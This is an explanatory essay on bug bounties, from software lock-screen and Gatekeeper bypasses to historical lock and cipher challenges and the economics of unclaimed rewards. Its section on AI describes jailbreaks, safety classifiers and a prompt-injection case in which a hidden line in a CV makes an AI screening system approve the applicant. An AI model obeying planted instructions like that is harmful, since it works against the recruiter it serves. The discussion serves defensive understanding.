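# Bug bounties for bypassing AI safeguards and security designs

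## What it means to pay for a bypass

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in a product under published rules. Software companies run most of them. For example, someone who finds a way into other people's accounts reports it to the company instead of using or selling it, and the company fixes the flaw and pays the finder. A bypass bounty is narrower. It rewards testers for defeating one named defence or design, by whatever flaw or trick works. Lockmakers and cipher inventors offered such prizes long before software existed. More recently, AI developers have begun paying outsiders to get past the filters meant to stop a model from, for example, helping someone make a chemical weapon. Some developers then cite the results as evidence that the defence is strong, especially when few or no testers succeeded.

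### Bug, vulnerability, exploit, bypass

A bug is a mistake in a program. Most bugs are only a nuisance, like a calendar that opens on the wrong week. *Vulnerability*, a page from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. Many vulnerabilities come from bugs, but others come from careless settings, design decisions or unexpected interactions between systems. BSA, a software industry association, defines an exploit as a program or sample code that makes a vulnerable system misbehave. A bypass is a way round a defence that leaves the defence running but ineffective.

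A flaw in a phone's lock screen illustrates all four terms. In 2022 a security researcher found that he could open any locked Google Pixel phone he had physical access to, as he recounts in *Accidental $70k Google Pixel Lock Screen Bypass* (xdavidhu, 2022). The bug was an error in the code that manages the phone's security screens. It was a vulnerability because it broke the rule that only the owner gets in. His exploit was five simple steps and involved no program, so BSA's definition is a little too narrow for it. The result was a bypass because he got in without guessing the PIN or forging a fingerprint, and the lock screen still kept out everyone who didn't know the steps.

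### Any flaw, or one named defence

Most bounties pay for whatever flaws testers find. The code-hosting company GitHub publishes a scale of rewards and a list of the sites that testers may examine, and lets them choose their targets. Apple even pays $1,000 for some low-impact flaws that it fixes only out of caution. The company learns about one flaw from each payment, but very little about the flaws that nobody has reported.

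Apple also offers a bounty for defeating Gatekeeper, the Mac feature that guards against malicious software when people install applications from outside Apple's own store. Under rules that took effect in November 2025, Apple offers $100,000 for a complete Gatekeeper bypass that requires no action from the user. Gatekeeper had been in the bounty programme since 2020, and Apple said it had never received a report of such a bypass. Apple would learn something about Gatekeeper as a whole from such a report.

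Some of the defences that companies single out are mitigations, which make a whole class of software flaws harder to exploit without removing the flaws. One example is Memory Integrity Enforcement, which Apple introduced with the iPhone 17. Apple says that its recent defences have made working exploits much slower and harder to develop. A tester who defeats a mitigation may rely on a familiar type of flaw, but the technique that makes the flaw usable again is new and worth paying for.

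One programme can include both kinds of offer. Google's general bounty for Android included a specific reward for lock-screen bypasses, up to $100,000 if the bypass affected several or all Pixel models.

### The life of a bounty report

A bounty program starts from its published rules, and GitHub's *Rules of Engagement*, as of May 2026, are typical. They begin with scope, which defines the systems and kinds of finding that can earn a reward. GitHub limits testers to accounts they own and listed sites that it runs itself. It forbids phishing and physical attacks, and excludes its own staff and contractors until six months after they leave. Testers may run automated tools within reason. For example, they may scan one machine once but not send 65,000 requests in two minutes.

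Limits like these protect customers, but they also exclude attacks that a criminal would use. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the NSA and Japanese, Dutch and British agencies. It recommends the widest possible scope, on the grounds that arbitrary boundaries do not constrain malicious actors, but says testers should exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm it.

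Testing somebody else's computer can be a crime, so bounty rules usually include a safe harbour, which is the developer's promise not to sue or ban testers who follow the rules. GitHub treats research within its policy as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. It also waives claims under the copyright law against circumventing technical protections. It warns testers that it cannot make the same promise for anyone else. CISA's sample wording partly addresses this by having the company promise to make its authorisation known if a third party takes the tester to court.

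The tester must then report the bypass and prove it. GitHub requires written instructions for reproducing the problem, and may refuse to pay for a report that has them only on video. Apple requires a working exploit before it pays its stated rewards. In some categories it also requires a Target Flag, a marker built into the operating system that a tester can capture only after gaining a certain degree of control. Apple can check the flag automatically, and the flag captured determines the size of the reward, so there is little room to dispute what the tester achieved.

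The company then sorts the report by severity. GitHub sets every amount according to its severity guidelines. Apple bases its payments on the outcome of the attack, whatever route the tester took. It pays up to $2 million for a remote attack that requires no action from the victim, and up to $500,000 for an attack by someone holding the locked device. Bonuses can raise the top figure above $5 million.

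Researchers often complain about how programmes treat duplicate reports of the same flaw. GitHub pays only for the first report it receives, if its staff can reproduce the problem. Apple pays for the first complete report, even if an incomplete one arrived earlier. In the Pixel case, Google's Android team opened an internal ticket within 37 minutes. Thirty-one days later, an automated email told the finder that another researcher had already reported the bug, which reduced his expected reward from $100,000 to nothing. Laszka (2018) lists duplicates, along with invalid reports, among the key problems that well-written programme rules might reduce. Duplicates also distort the record, since one payment may represent several independent discoveries.

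Fixing a bypass can take far longer than finding it. xdavidhu asked for an update on day 59 and got a template reply. Three months after his report, he installed Google's September update and found that the bypass still worked. He demonstrated it to Google engineers at their office and set a deadline of 15 October for going public. Google had planned the fix for December but moved it to November. It also acknowledged that its engineers had started work only because of his report, even though it was a duplicate, and made an exception to pay him $70,000. Google released the fix on 5 November 2022.

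The last step is disclosure, and the rules for it vary. GitHub asks finders to keep quiet until the fix is public and places no limits on what they write afterwards. At Apple, anyone who publishes early forfeits the reward. HackerOne runs bounty programmes for many companies, including GitHub. Under the default in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a resolved report becomes public within 30 days if neither side objects. The finder of the Pixel bypass let his own deadline pass because he was afraid to release a working method while the phones were still vulnerable.

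### Jailbreaks, safety classifiers and prompt injection

Developers train AI models such as chatbots to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. The difference matters because a person planning serious harm has many questions, and a single answer would not help them much. In August 2024, the AI company Anthropic extended its bounty to universal jailbreaks, with rewards of up to $15,000. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* defines a jailbreak as universal if it gets the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

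Developers often add a second layer of protection called a safety classifier, a separate AI model that checks requests or answers and blocks the forbidden ones. Much like a spam filter, it learns from labelled examples, gives each new text a score and blocks any that score above a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests, such as chemistry homework questions. A tester who wants a forbidden answer has to get past both the classifier and the model's own training. Anthropic's later bounties targeted classifiers of this kind.

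Prompt injection has a different attacker and a different victim. An attacker plants text in material an AI system reads, such as an email, to make the system follow the attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who asks an AI system to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it, and the system does. The recruiter, the legitimate user, has done nothing wrong. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 for security staff who were treating prompt injection as an old problem in a new form.

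### Why AI bypasses fit the software model badly

The bounty rules described above assume that a flaw can be reproduced on demand. A language model usually chooses each piece of its answer partly at random, so the same input may work only some of the time. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts, each independent of the others. An employee who tries it ten times to check the report has an 82 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time, while an attacker who tries it a hundred times has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. GitHub requires that its staff can fully reproduce a flaw, so it would reject such a report even though the weakness is real. A programme for jailbreaks therefore has to set a success rate and a number of attempts, and both choices affect how many valid claims it records.

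The checker also needs to examine the same system that the reporter used. In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers said that to act on a report they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location. Most of the 12 reporting systems that the researchers surveyed ask only for the model's name, or leave the other details to an open text box.

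Somebody also has to judge the output. It is easy to tell whether a locked phone has been opened, but a forbidden answer may be vague, wrong at a crucial step, or no more informative than a library book. Deciding whether it is harmful enough takes knowledge that few people have in a field such as chemical weapons. Anthropic's set number of questions makes the decision more orderly, but it still requires judgement. A technique that got answers to eight out of ten questions would earn the reward if the pass mark were five, but not if it were ten.

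Companies also differ on which bypasses qualify for a bounty, so a jailbreak that one company's programme is meant to reward can be out of scope at another. Longpre and colleagues define an AI flaw much as CERT/CC defines a vulnerability, but they widen the definition from violations of security policy to include violations of policy on safety and other undesirable effects. Under their definition, what counts as a flaw depends heavily on what a developer's policy forbids. Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three in its bounty programme, sending reports of forbidden content through separate channels.

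The hardest difference to overcome is in how the flaws are fixed. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command to the database behind it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately, so that data can never run as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a complete fix, and he warns against filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

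He advises reducing the likelihood and the damage, for instance by denying powerful tools to a system while it reads messages from strangers. This is ordinary engineering, and for some harms it works like a patch. It helps less against a jailbreak that only produces text, since no tool is involved. The developer can retrain the model or the classifier on the reported examples, which will probably stop the same wording and some similar wording, but may also block more innocent requests. Software repairs can be incomplete too, and CISA tells companies to search for other flaws of the same class when they fix one. But an engineer can normally point to the faulty code and show that it has been removed.

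Two ordinary bounty rules are awkward to apply to bypasses. One covers duplicate reports, which are easy to recognise when both lead to the same piece of code, but if two testers use differently worded jailbreaks, it is unclear whether they found one weakness or two. The other rule lets testers publish after the fix, but there is no obvious date for that when the fix is a matter of degree.

### Finding weaknesses and showing strength

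A company can use a bounty to find weaknesses or to show others, such as customers or regulators, that a design is strong. In the first case, a paid claim is the good outcome, because the company learns of a fault before an attacker could use it. In the second, the good outcome is a null result, a test or bounty in which nobody made a valid claim. Apple's 2025 announcement contains both uses. Apple raised the Gatekeeper reward to draw more research to the defence, and in the same passage reported that nobody had ever submitted a complete bypass.

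The two purposes favour different rules. A company looking for faults has reason to accept partial results and set a broad scope. A company that wants to show that its defence is undefeated benefits from a strict definition of defeat, even if it adopted that definition for good reasons. Outsiders cannot tell from an unclaimed reward alone whether the defence held, the reward was too small, the rules excluded the attacks that would have worked, or hardly anyone tried. Economists have been trying since 2002 to work out how much evidence an unclaimed reward provides. Apple's claim covers only complete bypasses that require no action by the user, and Apple did not disclose how many researchers had tried.

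## Public challenges to break locks, ciphers and software, 1790 to 2014

### The Bramah lock

In 1790 Joseph Bramah, a London lockmaker, put a padlock in the window of his Piccadilly workshop. In a notice beneath it, he promised 200 guineas to "the artist who can make an instrument that will pick or open this lock", according to Mental Floss's *The Man Who Picked Victorian London's Unpickable Lock*. He accepted applications only in writing. Bramah died in 1814 without having had to pay, and his firm left the lock in the window.

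Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith, came to London in 1851 to represent his employer at the Great Exhibition, according to Linda Hall Library's *Alfred Charles Hobbs* (2021). He wrote to the Bramah firm about the offer, and they agreed on terms on 19 July, according to the history *Bramah's 'Challenge Lock'*, or 22 July, according to an article reposted at dotat.at. Hobbs had 30 days to open the lock. It sat between two pieces of wood fixed to a wall with sealed screws, leaving only the keyhole and hasp within reach. Whenever Hobbs left, an iron band under his own seal covered the keyhole. Three arbitrators oversaw the attempt. If Hobbs opened the lock, they would try the key in it. If the key still worked, they would accept that he had picked the lock and not forced it.

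According to Amusing Planet's *The Invincible Bramah Lock* (2025), the arrangement nearly broke down. The firm demanded on 8 August to test the lock for damage, and Hobbs could not resume until 16 August. On 23 August he showed the open lock to two of the three arbitrators, after just over 51 hours of work spread over 16 days. The firm accepted that he had opened it but objected to his method and to the arbitrators' supervision. The wording of the notice was also disputed, because it mentioned one instrument and Hobbs had used three or four. The arbitrators found that he had not damaged the lock, and in early September the firm paid him £210 (200 guineas).

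George Price, a Victorian writer on locks, thought the result showed little about the locks then on sale. In *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, he pointed out that the lock in the window lacked at least three later improvements. Once Hobbs had appeared, the firm could not alter it without seeming to prepare a special lock for the occasion. Price also noted that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained how to pick such locks nearly twenty years earlier. The reward therefore went unclaimed for years after the method was published.

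Sources disagree about how many people tried to pick the lock before Hobbs. Price wrote that nobody had, the lock-tool seller UK Bump Keys counts one unsuccessful contestant, and Mental Floss mentions many. Price wrote closest to the events. If he was right, the 61 years the prize went unclaimed were no evidence that the lock was secure, though they did help its reputation. The magazine Cabinet (2006) quotes a newspaper writer of 1851 who recalled that people had thought Bramah's locks as impregnable as Gibraltar.

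### RSA-129 and the DES challenges

In August 1977 the inventors of the RSA cipher published an encrypted message in *Scientific American* and offered $100 to the first person to read it. RSA lets anyone encrypt a message with public numbers, but only someone with a secret key can decrypt it. The inventors turned their text into a number, raised it to the power 9007, divided the result by a public 129-digit number and published the remainder. The 129-digit number was the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who knows p and q can use (p − 1)(q − 1) to calculate the exponent that reverses the encryption. Nobody had published a faster way to read an RSA message than finding the two primes, so the prize was in effect for factoring one large number.

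The inventors did not expect to pay. Ron Rivest, one of them, had estimated that factoring a 125-digit number of this kind would take at least 40 quadrillion years on a machine doing a billion modular multiplications a second. Seventeen years later, about 600 volunteers with more than 1,600 computers collected the necessary data in under 220 days. In *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, whose title is the decrypted message, Atkins, Graff and colleagues reported finding the two primes on 2 April 1994. They suspected that Rivest had miscounted a zero, but even a tenth of his figure would have been far too high. Most of the error arose because faster factoring methods were invented after 1977. The offer had expired on 1 April 1982, but the magazine column had left out the deadline and everyone involved had forgotten it. The team won the prize anyway and gave it to the Free Software Foundation.

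The result was useful for estimating the work needed to factor larger numbers. Atkins and colleagues put the work for the 129-digit number at 4,000 to 6,000 mips years, where one mips year is a year of computing at a million instructions a second. The running time of their method grows roughly as exp(√(ln n × ln ln n)), where n is the number to factor. By that formula, a 512-bit number, the size commonly used at the time, takes about 92 times as much work, or at least 500,000 mips years. The team thought this was within reach of any organisation willing to spend a few million dollars and wait a few months. They warned that a newer algorithm might make the estimate too high.

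RSA Data Security, which sold encryption products, used prizes more deliberately in its challenges to break the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the American government had adopted in 1977. DES has a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys, and it was well known that an attacker with enough computers could try them all. The company wanted to show how cheap that had become. It published a message encrypted under a random key and offered $10,000 to whoever found the key. Its software had destroyed the key after encrypting the message, so not even the organisers knew it.

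The first contest opened on 29 January 1997. Volunteers organised by Rocke Verser, a programmer in Colorado, won it on 17 June after trying almost a quarter of the keys (Verser, 1997, *Internet-Linked Computers Challenge Data Encryption Standard*). In February 1998 a volunteer network called Distributed.Net won the second contest in 41 days. The third message appeared on 13 July 1998, and a purpose-built machine found the key in less than three days (Kocher, *Breaking DES*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that paid for the machine, reported that it cost under $250,000 and took 56 hours. In January 1999 the machine and Distributed.Net together found a key in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF, 1999).

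The last contest paid more for faster solutions. American Banker's *Another RSA Turkey-Shoot At U.S. Encryption Standard* listed prizes of $10,000 for a solution within 24 hours, $5,000 within 48 and $1,000 within 56, with no prize after that. Finishing times depend partly on luck. At 245 billion keys a second, the 1999 winners would have needed about 82 hours to try every key, and on average about 41 hours to find the right one. The search rate is a steadier measure, and it rose from a peak of 7 billion keys a second in June 1997 to 88 billion in July 1998 and 245 billion six months later.

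These contests left little room for dispute, because anyone could check that the right key turned the scrambled text into readable English. The company, which later became RSA Security, ran similar contests for other ciphers. In *Distributed Team Collaborates to Solve Secret-Key Challenge* (2002), it said they were meant to measure the strength of ciphers at various key sizes and confirm theoretical estimates. Finding one 64-bit key for its own cipher, RC5, had just taken 331,252 volunteers about four years.

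### The qmail guarantee

In March 1997 Daniel J. Bernstein promised $500 to whoever first published a "verifiable security hole" in the current release of qmail, the mail server program he had written. One example was a way for one user to take over another's account. *The qmail security guarantee* set no closing date and excluded faults outside qmail, such as operating system bugs. It also excluded denial-of-service attacks, which only overload a server, because every mail program is open to them. A group of qmail users added a $1,000 prize for one year under similar rules. Nobody claimed it, and the money went to the Free Software Foundation.

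Users treated the unclaimed reward as evidence that qmail was secure. In July 2003, when someone on a security mailing list asked whether it was "pretty secure", a member called Oneyed (2003) answered yes because no one had claimed the reward.

In May 2005 the security researcher Georgi Guninski published *Georgi Guninski security advisory #74, 2005*, which reported several flaws in qmail on 64-bit computers with a lot of memory. Such computers were rare when Bernstein wrote the program, and its code assumed that the length of any piece of data would fit into a 32-bit number, which can count to about four billion. Bernstein denied the claim, arguing that nobody gives gigabytes of memory to each copy of the receiving program, so no piece of data could grow long enough to cause trouble. In later lecture slides he conceded that this was the closest qmail had come to a security hole, and that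 the memory limit had saved it by pure luck.

Fifteen years later the security company Qualys audited qmail and found the same flaws still unfixed. In an advisory reproduced on sagredo.eu, Qualys reported that its researchers had exploited one of them remotely in a default installation. The memory limit that Bernstein relied on did not cover every part of qmail that an outsider could reach. In *Short notes on qmail security guarantee*, Guninski (2020) complained that Bernstein had still not paid.

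Whether Bernstein owed the money depends on how one reads a single sentence. On one reading, Guninski met the terms in 2005 and Qualys confirmed it, because the flaw was in the latest version of qmail's own code and Bernstein's exclusions did not mention memory. Bernstein's defence is that a hole counts only if somebody could use it on a real installation. The attack Guninski claimed in 2005 went through the receiving program, which administrators normally ran with limited memory, while Qualys got in through a different part. The defence is weaker than it looked in 2005, because the underlying mistake was the same and Bernstein, who was also the only judge, had declared it harmless. Someone who replied on the security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2020) took no side on the payment but thought other projects could learn from the case.

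### The SDMI watermark challenge

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) was a consortium of music companies that wanted to stop people from copying digital music. From 15 September to 8 October 2000, it invited the public to attack six of its technologies. Four were watermarks, which are faint changes to a recording that a player can detect but a listener should not hear. For each watermark, an entrant had to take a marked song and make the mark undetectable without changing how the song sounded. An online checker judged the entries. SDMI did not explain how the marks worked, and it allowed entrants to use its music files only during the challenge.

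A team from Princeton and Rice universities, including the computer scientist Edward Felten, took part. Craver, McGregor and colleagues reported in *Reading Between the Lines* that the team had defeated all four watermarks and that SDMI's own checker had confirmed it. They could not finish work on the other two technologies. The checker for one rejected even the correct samples SDMI had supplied, and SDMI never repaired it. The challenge for the other came with no music to examine.

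SDMI announced that entrants had broken only one of the six, according to eWeek's *Sound Hack?*. Part of the difference was over sound quality. SDMI used expert listeners to decide whether an altered song still sounded good enough, and Craver and colleagues acknowledged that some people disputed whether all their versions met that standard. They were confident that they could do better with more material. The rest of the difference was over whose attempts counted, since eWeek described the teams that claimed four successes as not having followed the official rules.

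SDMI offered $10,000 to be shared among those who broke a technology, but only if they signed an agreement giving up all rights to discuss what they had found. Some AI developers have since asked testers for silence too. Felten's team gave up the money in order to publish. On 9 April 2001 an SDMI lawyer, Matthew Oppenheim, wrote that disclosure would go beyond what the agreement on the music files permitted. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reported his warning that it could expose the team to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. GitHub now waives claims under that law for its testers. On 26 April Felten (2001) told a workshop in Pittsburgh that the team would not present the paper. It appeared that August at the USENIX Security conference and reported four broken technologies, while SDMI's announcement had indicated only one.

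### Telegram's contest

In December 2013 the messaging service Telegram offered $200,000 to the first person to break its encryption. The Next Web's *Secure messaging app Telegram offers $200,000 to the first person* (2013) reported that Pavel Durov, who backed Telegram, sent his brother Nikolai a daily encrypted message containing a secret email address. An entrant had to intercept and decrypt the message, then email its text and an account of the method to that address.

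Telegram announced the contest shortly after outsiders questioned Telegram's security, and it rejected their analysis. Critics objected to the contest at once. A report carried by cryptonewz (2013) quoted a Hacker News commenter who called it a publicity stunt. Others on the forum argued that someone might read messages without breaking the protocol, in which case the contest would be testing the wrong thing.

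Within days x7mz, a user of the Russian site Habrahabr, found that an attacker who took over Telegram's server could spy on supposedly secret chats without being detected by the check that users relied on. The flaw did not qualify for the prize because entrants could only watch the traffic between the brothers. Telegram acknowledged this on 21 December in *Crowdsourcing a More Secure Future* (2013) but still awarded x7mz $100,000. It also promised $500 to $100,000 or more for any report that led to a change in its code or settings, and kept the $200,000 prize open. In a later contest, worth $300,000, Telegram let entrants act as the server.

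Nobody had met the contest's conditions when Telegram paid x7mz. If Telegram had applied the rules strictly, the contest would have recorded no successful attack in the same week that x7mz found a serious flaw. Telegram deserves some credit for paying, but the decision was entirely its own, as Bernstein's decision not to pay had been his.

### Schneier's three arguments

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who ran the consultancy Counterpane Systems, had argued against such contests fifteen years earlier. In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, Schneier (1998) gave three reasons why a company's unclaimed prize does not show that its product is secure.

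His first argument was that most contests are unfair. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key, and they count partial and theoretical breaks as results. Contests often withhold the design and accept only one kind of break. His best example was FEAL, a cipher from the 1980s whose designers offered a prize for decrypting one file. Cryptographers broke FEAL repeatedly and by several methods, but nobody won the contest.

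SDMI fits this closely, since Craver and colleagues found that all six challenges supplied less information than a real pirate would have, and that the set-up ruled out one kind of attack a pirate could have tried. Telegram met half of Schneier's standard by publishing its protocol, but its definition of a win excluded the flaw that mattered. The DES contests and RSA-129 easily meet that standard, as Schneier said of the RSA contests generally. Bramah's challenge was both easier and harder than a real burglary, because a burglar would not have had 51 undisturbed hours or needed to leave the lock undamaged. The qmail offer is harder to fault on these grounds, because Bernstein's rule covered almost any hole in a program whose code people could read.

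Schneier's second argument was that nobody controls the analysis. If ten people each spend 100 hours on a contest, they may all have tried the same thing, or none of them may have been competent. The organiser sees only that nobody won. The Bramah lock is the best example, because historians cannot agree whether there were zero, one or many earlier attempts. Bernstein had no count of attempts either. Guninski published his flaws eight years after the offer opened, and another researcher then wrote on the Full Disclosure mailing list that he had already noticed the problem and had been "sitting on this for some time". He had not claimed the reward.

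The argument does not apply to the DES contests, where the organisers of the search counted the keys. Verser's group could report that it had tried 17.7 quadrillion of them because the attack was known and its steps were all alike. Nobody can list in advance all the mistakes a program might contain, so the hours spent on qmail or on SDMI's watermarks would not have meant the same thing even if someone had recorded them.

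The third argument was that experts would do better to take paid work or publish papers. At $125 an hour, which Schneier thought conservative for a competent analyst, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks of work. At that rate, Bernstein's $500 covered four hours. The analyst may also find nothing, lose to someone faster or deal with a company that refuses to pay.

The five cases mostly support Schneier's view of what motivates people. EFF built its machine to counter official claims that cracking DES took months and millions of dollars. Felten's team gave up its share of the prize. Hobbs was in London to promote an American lock firm, and opening a famous British lock was worth more to him than the 200 guineas. But the cases also show that a prize can attract expert work by making the target famous, even when it doesn't pay for the work. Schneier acknowledged this about the RSA contests, which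 he thought had drawn attention to research that people already wanted to do. Telegram's $200,000 prize was much larger, equal to about forty weeks of work at Schneier's 1998 rate, and Telegram received a useful report from x7mz within days. Whether the money or the publicity attracted x7mz is unknown.

A reply on the Cypherpunks mailing list, *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), added to Schneier's list that someone able to break a product might keep quiet until it shipped, when the knowledge would be worth more. Another Cypherpunks reply pointed out that a sponsor has a strong interest in measuring the state of the art. Schneier's objection still holds, but this interest explains why an honest company might run a contest that proves nothing to its customers.

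He closed by imagining that he offers $10,000 to anyone who breaks into his house and steals a book, and nobody does. Perhaps no burglar heard of the offer, or one got in and decided to come back when there was something better to steal. Perhaps someone worked out how to forge the title to the house, which would not count as stealing a book. Something much like the last case happened to Telegram over a week in December 2013.

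### What a standing offer adds

Schneier was writing mainly about short contests with narrow rules, and the best reply to him is that the qmail guarantee was a different kind of offer. It had no closing date, so experts could examine the program whenever it interested them. The code was open, and the offer did not prescribe a method or a target file. The program was also widely used on the internet, which gave people reasons besides the $500 to study it. Schneier judges a system's trustworthiness by how much analysis it has received, and he named wide deployment as one of the things that attract analysis. His own contest was also broad, promising $10,000 for the best outside criticism of Twofish, a cipher he had helped design, whether or not the criticism broke it.

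A comparison with sendmail, the older mail program Bernstein wanted qmail to replace, partly supports the reply. Bernstein noted that people found fourteen security holes in sendmail in 1996 and 1997 alone. Researchers published nothing comparable about qmail before 2005, and the flaw they published then looked harmless. Eight years without a serious published flaw in a popular program with open code is evidence of good design. Bernstein attributed this record to rules such as giving each part of the program as few privileges as possible, and those rules would have been just as good without the reward.

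Keeping an offer open for a long time does not make it convincing by itself, since Bramah's offer stood for 61 years and may have had no takers in that time. A broad scope does not help either if the rule is clear only in easy cases. Bernstein's phrase "verifiable security hole" seemed precise until someone had to decide whether a hole counts when it needs an unusual amount of memory. In the DES contests, finding the right key settled who had won. Bramah's firm disputed the outcome as stubbornly as Bernstein did, but it had agreed beforehand to three arbitrators and a test with the key, and it paid within weeks. A standing offer would be more convincing with an outside judge, and Bernstein could easily have appointed one in 1997.

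When an offer stays open for years, it can also become unclear exactly what has survived. The Bramah firm responded to Hobbs by fitting the lock with its current improvements and putting it back in the window with the challenge renewed, so the earlier record no longer applied to it. The qmail program stayed the same, but the computers running it changed until an assumption that was safe in 1997 became a vulnerability.

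## The economics of unclaimed rewards, from 2002

Buyers can seldom tell secure software from insecure software, so they have little reason to pay more for security. In *Information Security Economics*, Anderson and Moore compare this to economist George Akerlof's used-car market. A town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500, but nobody would sell a good car at that price, so the price falls to about $1,000. The problem can be worse for software, because the company selling it may not know how secure it is either. From 2002, a few researchers asked whether rewards for finding flaws, including unclaimed rewards, could supply the missing information.

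### The market price of a vulnerability

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002), then at Harvard, proposed a measure of security that companies could compete on. He called it the cost to break, the least anyone could expect to spend to find and exploit a vulnerability in a system. He took the idea from cryptography, where analysts add up what an attacker would pay for the cheapest machines and the best known methods. By this reasoning, a system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money.

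Nobody can directly add up the cost of finding an unknown software flaw, so Schechter proposed using rewards to measure it. A company would pay for every distinct vulnerability, repair each one and wait for the reports to stop. If a $10,000 reward then went unclaimed, the company could say that its product cost at least $10,000 to break, since anyone able to find a flaw for less would have done so and kept the difference. The company could also offer to buy a working exploit for a rival's product. If someone sold it one for $2,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the rival's product cost at most $2,000 to break. A trusted third party would confirm the purchase without revealing the flaw, because otherwise the rival could repair a flaw that the company had paid for.

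The upper limit on the cost of breaking a rival's product is much better supported than the minimum for the company's own, because one sale of a flaw shows that a product is cheap to break. To treat an unclaimed reward as a minimum, Schechter had to assume that everyone who could profitably find a flaw would look for one, that finders would sell to the highest bidder, and that the company had fixed every flaw it knew about. He said RSA's factoring prizes, by then worth up to $200,000, set a reassuring minimum for the cost of breaking its cipher. But such a minimum holds only while attack methods stay the same, and new factoring methods had already overturned the estimate behind RSA-129.

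The assumption about where finders sell is doubtful. *Economic factors of vulnerability trade and exploitation* (2017) describes a criminal market in which exploit prices were as high as or higher than those in legitimate markets. A seller can also earn more than the price one buyer pays by selling the same exploit several times. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) cites a report that two or three Russian groups had been selling the same Windows exploit for $4,000. A group with ten customers would have earned $40,000, so an unclaimed reward of $4,000 or even $20,000 would not have shown that the flaw was unknown.

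Schechter acknowledged that his $1,000 example fails if a thief can reuse an exploit to spread the cost over ten or more thefts. In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, Schechter and Smith considered a vulnerability that opens many installations of the same product. If 500 customers each keep $100 behind that product, the thief compares the cost of the attack with $50,000. In *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (2005), Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, including Schechter, still measured a product's strength by the cost of finding a flaw, but they treated risk as a separate quantity that also depends on the number of potential adversaries.

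### Bug auctions

A high fixed reward is an expensive way to learn the price of a flaw, because the company pays the full amount even for flaws that testers could have found in an afternoon. Schechter therefore suggested starting with a low reward and raising it over time. Andy Ozment, a researcher at Cambridge, recognised this as a reversed Dutch auction. In a Dutch auction, the seller starts with a very high price and lowers it until somebody buys. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) describes a company as the only buyer, which raises its price until a tester sells.

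In his worked example, the reward starts at $100 and grows by $1 an hour, reaching $436 after 14 days without a report. A tester who reports a security flaw collects the full amount, a tester who reports a minor defect collects a tenth of it, and the reward then returns to $100. Testers can delay reporting a flaw to get a larger reward, but they risk losing it if somebody else reports the flaw first. The company releases the product once the reward has gone unclaimed for some time. It then sets a new minimum of $250, and after 32 days without a report it advertises an unclaimed reward of $1,018.

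Ozment assumed that testers are indifferent to risk and that some flaws are easier to find than others. Eric Rescorla had recently argued that flaws may instead be found more or less at random. If he was right, two testers would rarely find the same flaw, and neither would lose much by waiting to report it. A long period without reports might then mean only that testers were waiting for a higher reward.

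Ozment also considered how people could cheat. A tester might report a flaw and sell it to criminals before the repair, so he proposed withholding part of the reward if attacks appeared in that time. A company embarrassed by a large reward might plant a flaw and have an accomplice report it to reset the price. He thought damage to the company's reputation would usually deter this. An independent party, which the qmail offer lacked, would hold the money and judge the claims.

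Some of Ozment's advice makes an unclaimed reward harder to interpret. Testers who knew they were few could agree to hold out for more money, so Ozment told companies to keep the exact number secret. In Schechter's version, the company would not know how many people were testing. Ozment proposed a discount for testers who registered in advance with the independent party, which would give that party a rough count. Customers also need this count to decide how much to trust an unclaimed reward, but under Ozment's rules they would get at most an approximate figure, and only when the number was small.

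He listed other drawbacks that he could not design away. A company that advertises a $20,000 reward has to keep paying it, even if a rush of new reports follows the product's release. Every repair is public, so a rival that doesn't pay for reports can point to its own shorter list of flaws as if its product were better.

### Böhme's comparison and software derivatives

In *Vulnerability markets*, Rainer Böhme (2005), a researcher at the Technical University of Dresden, announced a lecture on what an unknown exploit is worth. His comparison of the possible markets followed in 2006. According to Financial Cryptography, he considered public bug challenges, brokers, derivatives and insurance, besides auctions like Ozment's. Brokers buy reports of flaws and pass them to paying subscribers, who can protect themselves before a fix exists. Anderson and Moore point out that the brokers did not publish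 their prices, so outsiders could not use the prices as a measure.

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on a later event. In Böhme's scheme a dealer issues them in pairs. One pays a fixed sum if nobody finds a vulnerability in a given program by a set date, and the other pays if somebody does. If the contract that pays $100 on discovery trades at $30, traders are putting the chance of a discovery at about 30 per cent. Unlike an unclaimed reward, the price is available every day and moves when opinions change. Anderson and Moore add that software companies, their investors and insurers could use the contracts to protect themselves against losses.

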